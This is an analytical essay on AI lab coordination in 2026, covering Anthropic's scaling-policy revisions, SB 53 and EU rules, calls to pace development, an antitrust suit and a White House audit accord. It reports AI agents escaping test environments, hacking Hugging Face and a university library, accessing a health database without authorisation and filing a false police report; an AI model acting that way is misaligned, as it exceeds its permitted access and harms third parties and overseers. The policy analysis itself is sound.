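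The thresholds did not persuade others as Anthropic had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but it could not show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and labs release more powerful models before such studies end. Governments had moved slowly, and the highest levels of the policy looked unattainable. RAND had written that the security needed against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

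Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted the company's judgement, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold might lead to a long pause, which put staff under pressure to find that it had not. There is some evidence for this. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. Critics can reasonably see this timing as evidence that Anthropic removed a rule just as it was about to apply. In Anthropic's favour, it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which cover part of what the old rule would have required.

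Williams and Freund also took a rather negative view at first and became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the release clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because they doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because a company using its release clause would be tempted to understate the risk it was adding. They still worry that other labs will weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that, by its own reasoning, it is obliged to campaign harder for regulation.

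Other critics regard the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the company abandoned several commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Some people who had followed Anthropic closely said that its employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company in advance, and that people had chosen jobs on that understanding. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he concedes that people could easily think the promise was binding and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund report that the change made some people trust the company less. A lab that had promised less in 2023 would have been harder to accuse, so other companies may learn to make weaker promises rather than to keep strong ones.

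Karnofsky has a good case on the wording. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which compares the 2024 version with its predecessor, notes that the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic followed this procedure, and it says no rival had yet forced the choice it feared. Version 3.0 is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, but version 3.0 allows it to do so if it can justify the decision.

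The right to revise may matter more for coordination than whether Anthropic used it properly. If a lab thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a rival will rewrite its promise before keeping it becomes burdensome, the lab can be at most 60 percent confident that the rival will keep it, below the two-thirds required in the earlier assurance game. Karnofsky might accept this, since he does not see the race as a coordination problem. In his view, some companies close behind the leaders would treat another lab's pause as an opportunity, and a promise would not change their minds. This differs from Anthropic's official reasoning, in which the careful labs would do more if the others did too.

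### What California and the EU enforce

Safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. This requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they reduce that risk, but the companies choose the thresholds themselves.

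SB 53 still allows a company to rewrite its framework. If the change is material, the company has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore punish a lab for secretly breaking its own framework, but not for openly weakening it. A release clause is part of the framework, so a lab that uses the clause properly commits no breach. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

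Anthropic meets SB 53's requirements with a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically break the law. But SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which could apply to a lab that lied about its policy. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Both rules could help reveal breaches sooner.

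The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further in one respect. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to continue developing or selling a model only if its major risks are "determined to be acceptable". Each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk but has to justify them to the EU's AI Office, and it must give the office its framework and a record of every change. A company can still rewrite its framework, but the office can object to the new version.

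Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the duties behind the code come from the EU's AI Act and bind any company that sells the most capable models in Europe, though a company can comply without following the code. From August 2026, the Act allows the European Commission to fine such companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither law forces a lab to match its most careful rival, but both give every lab some reason to keep its word whatever the others do.

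### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, of 2 April, it made clear that it might pause even in cases its appendix does not cover, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4. Later that month, in version 3.2, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It had the most trouble with the threshold for automated research, which it rewrote twice.

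Under the current wording, a lab's models reach that threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR examined the private version and, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at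 both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Even assessors with extensive access to the lab's data could not be certain whether it had reached its own threshold.

Rivals can judge even less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. This is a sensible precaution in a race, but it prevents those developers from checking how Anthropic applies its policy.

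In a 10 November amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Once Anthropic made this determination, its policy called for security research, fuller logs, and reports with outside review. The policy would have required a delay only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, or that all such competitors had stronger protections than its own.

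In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise, although that promise also covered training. Amodei still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and said he hoped to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. Version 3.4 of the policy was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, and rivals could not learn from it how long the pause would last.

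## The 2026 calls to slow down together and the lawsuit they drew

In the six months before Anthropic's release pause, people at the leading labs called more and more openly for a shared slowdown. They made a few promises unconditionally, made others conditional on their rivals, and asked governments for the rest.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic expects to slow down or pause if other labs verifiably do | Conditional |
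| Late July | Employees of rival labs ask the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI | Call for government action |
| 12 September | Amodei commits Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators | Unilateral |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes common limits on the rate of progress | Conditional on other labs and partly on government |
| 12 September | Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse the essay | Agreement in principle |
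| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption or a law | Unilateral, but without a specific limit |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes five principles for legislation | Call for law |
| 30 November | Anthropic pauses the general release of new advanced models | Unilateral |

### A conditional offer and a petition

On 4 June the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help. Axios reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code. The company thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

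Anthropic also said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so, but it did not commit to this. It had earlier offered, in the appendix to its scaling policy, to match its rivals' safety arguments, while the new statement was about the pace of development. Anthropic did not specify which developers would have to slow down, by how much, or who would check.

Nobody had a reliable way to verify a slowdown at a rival lab, so no rival could have met the condition in June. Anthropic knew this and promised to help build "the systems that a credible slowdown or pause would require", in a passage reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement* (2026). Until those systems exist, a lab can make such an offer with little risk of having to honour it, so its rivals learn little from the offer. If every lab makes the same offer,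 they may all wait for another to start.

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted Washington to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many people could sign, since those who disagreed about whether it was time to slow down could still agree to prepare.

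The people who had signed by 28 July came mostly from four companies, according to a copy of the list that a GitHub user made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The shares of staff below use a slightly later count of signers, which Mowshowitz quotes, and LinkedIn's employee numbers.

| Employer | Signers | Share of staff | Among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
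| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind |
| Meta | 62 | Not estimated | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |

Mowshowitz found one company conspicuously missing, Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI.

The signatures are somewhat better evidence of what the labs want than a company's promise, because a lab that planned to hurry could still promise to be careful. Hundreds of people each decided to sign, including several who would have to carry out a slowdown. Of the 1,134 signers, 267 withheld their names, which suggests that some of them thought signing was risky. But the signers would lose little if the government never acted. Most were not defying their employers either, since Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the result.

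OpenAI was also cautious about timing in its endorsement. It believed that "at some point in the future" AI might speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, complained that wording such as "may need" understated the danger. Geoff Penington, one of OpenAI's signers, warned that a coordinated slowdown would be difficult and raise antitrust issues.

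On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together anyway, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. However, the letter does not protect the labs from an antitrust suit.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

Eight days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that spending more on safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly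 could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks on their own, so researchers could have learned little about such behaviour by studying them for longer. Current models do these things, and he believed that an extra year or two of research before they reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing, as he used the word, meant that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators would confirm this.

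Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so regardless of what its rivals did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said parts of this second step were legally difficult and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

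If all the labs slow down together, no lab has to lose its position, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. But he did not propose a specific limit or a way to measure progress. The labs would therefore have to decide whether a limit applies to the whole frontier or to each lab separately, a question OpenAI left open in 2023.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals answered within nine hours. His essay appeared at 10 a.m. New York time. An hour later Musk, whose company had been missing from the July petition, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

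These replies made it more plausible that all four labs would prefer a slower race, but they required almost no sacrifice and contained no limit, date or measure. A lab could have immediately begun training its next model at full speed without clearly breaking its word. Another of Altman's statements involved a greater sacrifice. In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Staying private spares OpenAI some pressure from investors, although it does not in itself slow the development of the company's models.

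### Evaluators, pauses and plans

Embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic's lead. In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with them. No other lab, including OpenAI, appears to have announced the same by early December.

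The evaluators are supposed to check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the lab's training process and its finished models. This could expose a breach sooner, which matters a great deal in the repeated game. An evaluator who sees a training run speed up can report it months before rivals see the resulting model.

Rivals benefit from an evaluation only if the evaluator can tell them what it found. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic in October, the company had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and every lab has similar reasons for secrecy. To address this, evaluators could publish only whether a lab kept a particular promise, without revealing how its models work. They would also need to be independent of the lab. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a lab that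 invited an evaluator voluntarily could presumably dismiss it, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

OpenAI paused training twice. Axios reported in July that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to stop training its models and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend and that the company was pausing training a second time.

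These pauses show that a leading lab can stop training, at least briefly, without a promise from its rivals. They are weaker evidence that it would do so to slow a race. A company whose agents break into other companies' systems faces lawsuits and lost customers, so it has its own reasons to stop until it fixes the problem. It has less reason to delay a model that works well and brings in money but might contribute to a catastrophe later. OpenAI's pauses also did not depend on what its rivals did or oblige them to respond.

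Anthropic's release pause came eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The pause costs the company sales and protects the public from some misuse, but Anthropic's researchers can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one. The pause may therefore do little about recursive self-improvement, the danger Amodei put first in September.

Anthropic's share filing makes this a serious concern. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", his term for recursive self-improvement, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. In his September essay, Amodei had written that companies must pursue such self-improvement very carefully, if at all. A company can hold both positions if it thinks that everyone should slow down but that it can't risk doing so alone. Still, a rival that read the filing would have little reason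 to expect Anthropic to hold back before there was an agreement.

In his November essay, Amodei turned to law. He proposed legislation based on five principles:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to test the models and submit to audits.
- They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would pace frontier development more generally.

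He added that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it ever came to believe that nobody could build it safely.

Amodei also described the second step of his plan differently. In September he wrote that frontier companies would coordinate with each other, and in November that democratic governments and industry would work together to govern the pace. He did not explain the change, and he may only have been summarizing. But the second description is safer for a company that customers have sued for agreeing with its competitors.

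### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after the first essay, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The users come from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

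The plaintiffs allege that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses. They argue that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

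The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and his rivals' replies were the acceptance. They say the confirmation came on 15 September, when OpenAI's Chris Lehane disclosed the company's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns, and they don't need to, because good intentions would not make an agreement to limit output lawful.

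The plaintiffs also cite the companies' statements about antitrust law as evidence. Amodei had written that some conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to proceed without a waiver as proof of intent.

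This is probably less damaging than it sounds. A careful company asks about the law when the law is unclear, and it may learn that its plan is legal. Altman may also have gone ahead because he had a different kind of cooperation in mind, such as joint work on tests, which needs no exemption if the labs design it well. Fortune notes that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. It would be odd if a lawful request for permission helped prove the case against the company that made it, though a court might still consider what the request reveals about the company's plans.

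The plaintiffs' first difficulty is proving an agreement. The executives' replies can be read either as promises to act or as mere agreement with an opinion. Hassabis's remark that the details needed working through suggests that the companies had not settled any terms. The evidence against SpaceXAI looks especially weak, since Musk's reply was three words long and Lehane did not name SpaceXAI as part of the talks. Each executive could also have reached the same view independently after a summer of security breaches, and that kind of explanation defeated the plaintiffs in *Twombly*.

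However, a court could infer an agreement, as the Supreme Court did in *Interstate Circuit*. Like the letter to the film distributors in that case, Amodei's proposal for industry-wide limits made sense only if the others joined, and three of his rivals responded publicly within hours. The private talks also help the plaintiffs. The companies have a good defense if they discussed only testing standards, but if they discussed release dates or training plans, their public statements would be much more damaging to them. The plaintiffs could learn what was discussed only if a judge let the case reach the stage where they can demand documents.

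The plaintiffs may find it harder to prove harm than to prove an agreement. They argue that subscribers will pay for services that improve more slowly than they should. To show this, they would have to compare the models the companies sold with the better ones they would have sold without the agreement. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and the slowdown makes the service worth 5 percent less, the loss is $1 a month, or about 20 cents for the six days between the essay and the lawsuit. Ten million such subscribers would lose $120 million over a year, which the court would triple to $360 million. But if the companies kept improving their models at the same speed, subscribers lost nothing.

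The labs' best defence against the claim of harm is that they did not slow down, which is also what their critics accuse them of. To convince its rivals of its restraint, a lab would have to show them evidence that the plaintiffs could use in court.

Besides triple damages, the plaintiffs want a jury trial and an injunction, a court order barring the companies from carrying out the alleged agreement. To get an injunction, they would only need to show a threat of harm, so it matters less that the essay is recent. Such an order could forbid the labs from coordinating their pace, but each lab could still slow down for its own reasons, with the kind of pause that OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried alone.

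The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these questions by early December 2026, but the lawsuit may already affect what labs say to each other. Public statements help labs coordinate because every rival hears them at once and knows that the others have too. If plaintiffs can present those statements as offers and acceptances, company lawyers will advise executives to speak more vaguely or not at all.

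The labs also face legal pressure from the opposite direction. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court over incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists attempts to hack a university library, unauthorised access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court order rather than damages. A lab can respond to both lawsuits by taking more care on its own, but it may fall behind its rivals as a result, and the law gives it no assurance that they will take more care too.

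### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wanted the US government to mediate between the labs "or at least enable" their discussions. He wrote that the government would not have to take part but would need to issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. ABC News reported that Altman thought OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption or legislation, although he also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards.

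The two positions conflict less than they seem. The labs can already do much joint testing lawfully, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025, so Altman was right that they could start. But Amodei also proposed limits on the rate of progress, which a court could treat as limits on output. If Altman meant that OpenAI could agree to such limits with its rivals without an exemption, he was taking a large legal risk.

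Only Congress could grant a waiver that reliably protects the labs from private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers in *Buist*, through a law like the one that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed in July. President Trump made such a law harder to pass by using social media to reject the calls for regulation and by describing efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune.

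Some critics think the labs should not get an exemption. On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a cartel in the name of safety. Cohere competes with those labs, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute. A slowdown by the leaders would help a smaller company catch up, but common standards might hurt it if they require tests and security that only the largest companies can afford. An exemption that covered limits on speed but not rules about who may sell a model would address part of this concern.

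Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the industry policing itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, and he thinks regulation can change the incentives. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The company was preparing to sell shares, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, and had told investors that it might eventually compete for $30 trillion in revenue. A limit that kept every lab in its current position would benefit the leader most, even if the leader proposed it for good reasons.

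The signers of the July petition had some sympathy with this. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wanted democratic processes rather than individual labs to decide the pace of progress. He thought the public first needed to know much more about how labs train their models and use them internally. On this view, an exemption is useful if it lets labs prepare the measurements and inspections that a law would need, but the labs should not set the limit.

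Late on 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, Berkowitz reported. If they did not, Sacks wrote, people would know that their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

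Refusing this dare would be weaker evidence of insincerity than Sacks suggests. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a lab that badly wants everyone to slow down does worse by slowing down alone, so it would refuse just as an insincere lab would. And if OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the dare together, they would be doing what the plaintiffs in *Buist* say is illegal. The dare is a better response to claims that a lab can do nothing alone. Anthropic's release pause partly met it, at a real cost in sales, and any lab can admit evaluators or spend longer on testing without consulting a rival.

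### Developers in China

Sacks and others also argued that slowing down would let China catch up. Chinese labs had not joined the July petition or answered Amodei's essay, and Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. The Chinese developer Zhipu did sign the Seoul commitments in 2024, but its promise to publish a framework was much less demanding than a slowdown would be.

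Amodei accepted that the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down alone. If they slow down by more than that, he wrote, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. For example, if the American labs are nine months ahead and the Chinese labs keep advancing at full speed, a slowdown that delays the American labs by more than nine months would put them behind.

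| Speed of the American labs | Months until the Chinese labs catch up | Progress the American labs make in that time | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of normal | 36 | 27 months' worth | 9 months |
| Half of normal | 18 | 9 months' worth | 9 months |
| Complete stop | 9 | None | 9 months |

The delay gained is always nine months, the same as the lead, and a gentler slowdown only spreads it over a longer period. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, so a nine-month lead would not be enough without China's cooperation or some way of extending the lead. This is partly why he favours keeping American export controls on advanced computing hardware.

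The calculation may be too pessimistic, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models, including by distilling them. If American labs went at half speed and Chinese labs slowed to 80 percent of their normal speed as a result, they would need 30 months to catch up, and the delay would grow to 15 months. The calculation may also be too optimistic, because the American government would probably abandon the slowdown well before its lead reached zero.

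For international agreements, Amodei proposed starting with what both sides could most easily accept. ABC News lists his suggestions in order of difficulty: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body; and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

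The comparison is more helpful on incentives than on verification. Satellites could count missile silos, but a government would find it much harder to measure how quickly a foreign lab's models are improving, especially if the lab uses its best models only internally. The first suggestion requires less checking but would do little to slow the race. By November the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each side learn of accidents sooner, but it wouldn't require either side to slow down.

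Chinese competition also affects the U.S. antitrust dispute. If American customers can easily switch to Chinese models, a joint slowdown by four American labs does them less harm, which would help the labs in court. But switching would also reward developers that did not slow down, so the labs' most useful evidence in court would also show that their slowdown was unlikely to last.

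## The White House accord of September 2026

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House on 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei proposed common limits on the rate of progress. The one-page safety pledge deals with audits rather than speed. Each company promised that its own staff, an outside auditor and its board would check its safety controls.

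Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. President Trump signed it too. On the same day, he ordered the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The accord also uses the new term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, so its name misleadingly suggests that it is about a far more advanced kind of AI.

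### Four layers of checks

The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The first layer is a set of "robust internal controls". For example, a lab might require two employees to approve any copying of model weights. The second is an internal check that the controls work, so a reviewer might search the logs for copies that only one person approved. In the third, an "independent external auditor" runs its own tests instead of trusting the reviewer. In the fourth, a committee of the company's board evaluates the reports from the internal check and the external auditor.

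The accord's four steps resemble the way American listed companies check their accounts, but the accord has no comparable law to enforce it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, barred auditors from selling their clients certain other services, and created a body to inspect auditors. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

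The fourth layer, a board committee that reads the auditors' reports, may be the most useful inside a lab. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI's staff had seen the danger, but its executives failed to act on it. The committee would hear of such a warning even if the executives had dismissed it. It would still have to be willing to overrule them, which is harder at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors.

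A bad report also does not stop a release by itself. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs a firm that audits AI companies, considers a case where an evaluator finds a serious cybersecurity weakness in a frontier model and the developer then decides whether to test further, fix the problem or restrict the release. A lab could therefore receive a damning report and still release the model on schedule. The 2023 commitments also did not tie the decision to release a model to the results of red-teaming.

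### The accord beside the 2023 commitments

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | Fifteen companies in two rounds, then Apple in 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| **Scope** | Testing, security, reporting, labelling and research, partly limited to the most capable new models | Controls on frontier AI, and checks on those controls |
| **Precision** | Clear on a few items, such as publishing a report | Clear that there must be an auditor and a committee, vague on what they must do |
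| **Who can observe a breach** | Anyone, if a report or watermark is missing; almost nobody, if security is weak | Anyone who can learn that there is no auditor or committee; otherwise the auditor and the board |
| **Penalty** | None of its own | None of its own |
| **End date** | When regulations on the same issues take effect | No fixed date; the steps may later become law |
| **Limit on pace** | None | None |

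All six companies except xAI had already signed in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon, which also signed in 2023 and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six. It is unclear whether they declined or were not asked.

Nvidia, one of the signatories, supplies the computing hardware that labs race to get. Askell and colleagues had suggested early access to new hardware as a reward for careful labs. If Nvidia had promised to serve companies with good audits first, a careless lab would have had to wait longer for the hardware it wants. None of the four steps includes such a promise, and Nvidia would have little reason to make one, since it sells more chips when labs build faster.

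Amodei, Musk and Google DeepMind's Hassabis had all endorsed pacing earlier in the month, but the accord that three of their companies signed does nothing to slow any lab down. Trump said that day that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. OpenAI was already showing more restraint than the accord calls for. It had halted the rollout of a new model the day before over safety concerns, and Altman told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

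The accord is fairly safe under antitrust law because it sets no limit. The plaintiffs in *Buist* would have little to object to in a promise to hire an auditor, since it does not commit any company to sell less or release later. If it did, Trump's signature would not protect the companies. They would run more risk if they all hired the same auditor and it passed one lab's release dates to another.

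### What an outside audit adds

An outside auditor can privately inspect what a lab's rivals cannot see, such as how well the lab guards its model weights, and announce only whether the defences work. This lets the lab reassure its rivals without revealing the details.

How much this helps depends on the chance that an audit exposes a breach. Call that chance q in each round, and take the original prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. By hurrying for one round, a lab gains 2 immediately. With probability q its rival finds out and cooperation ends, which costs the lab 2 in every later round. Those losses are worth 2d/(1 − d) today, where d is the weight the lab gives the next round. Keeping the promise is at least as good when 2 is no more than q × 2d/(1 − d), or

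d ≥ 1/(1 + q).

If the audit always exposes a breach, d has to be at least 0.5, as before. Real audits will expose fewer breaches, because the auditor has to look in the right place, recognise what it finds and report it, and the rivals then have to hear about it. Suppose the audit has an 80 percent chance of covering the area where the lab is cheating, and the auditor then has a 75 percent chance of finding the problem. If the auditor publishes whatever it finds, q is 0.6 and d has to be at least about 0.63. If the report from the same audit goes only to the board and has a one-in-ten chance of leaking, q drops to 0.06 and d has to be at least 0.94.

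Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the board. Zuckerberg described the same process in remarks quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026): internal risk reviews, then outside auditors and evaluators, then a review of their reports by the directors. The process does not include publishing the reports. A private audit can still make a lab safer, since the directors may insist on fixes. But it gives much less support to the argument that pledges reassure rivals, because a rival that never sees the results has no more reason to slow down than before.

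Publishing a detailed report in full might provoke a rival to speed up. A short public statement of what the auditor examined, what it left out and whether the controls worked would avoid most of this risk. Desai asks for something similar, warning that if an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and finds nothing wrong, customers may take the result as an endorsement of the whole system. Rival labs could make the same mistake, although they would know better than most customers which questions the auditor had skipped.

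Desai mainly objects that the accord does not define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is auditing. Desai's company sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

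The damage can be large even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a rival thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that an auditor passes 95 percent of careful labs and 20 percent of careless ones. A pass from one randomly chosen auditor raises the rival's confidence that the lab is careful to about 83 percent, above the two-thirds that a lab needed in the assurance game. Now let the lab try four auditors, whose errors are independent, and show only a favourable report. A careless lab will find at least one auditor to pass it 59 percent of the time, so a pass raises the rival's confidence only to about 63 percent, below the two-thirds needed. In practice a lab would hardly need to try four, because auditors know that a reputation for leniency wins clients.

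The obvious remedy is for someone other than the lab to assign the auditor, or at least to decide who qualifies. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning in September would certify auditors, which could partly solve the problem. But the labs would be setting the standards for their own auditors, so much would depend on how independent the body was.

How often labs are checked also matters. Desai mentions a new service from the American accountants' association and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, which combines a standard audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. A lab that started cheating just after an annual audit could go undetected for a year, compared with three months under quarterly tests.

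### How binding is "morally binding"?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), *Newsweek* responded that morality is perhaps the last word one would associate with corporate boardrooms.

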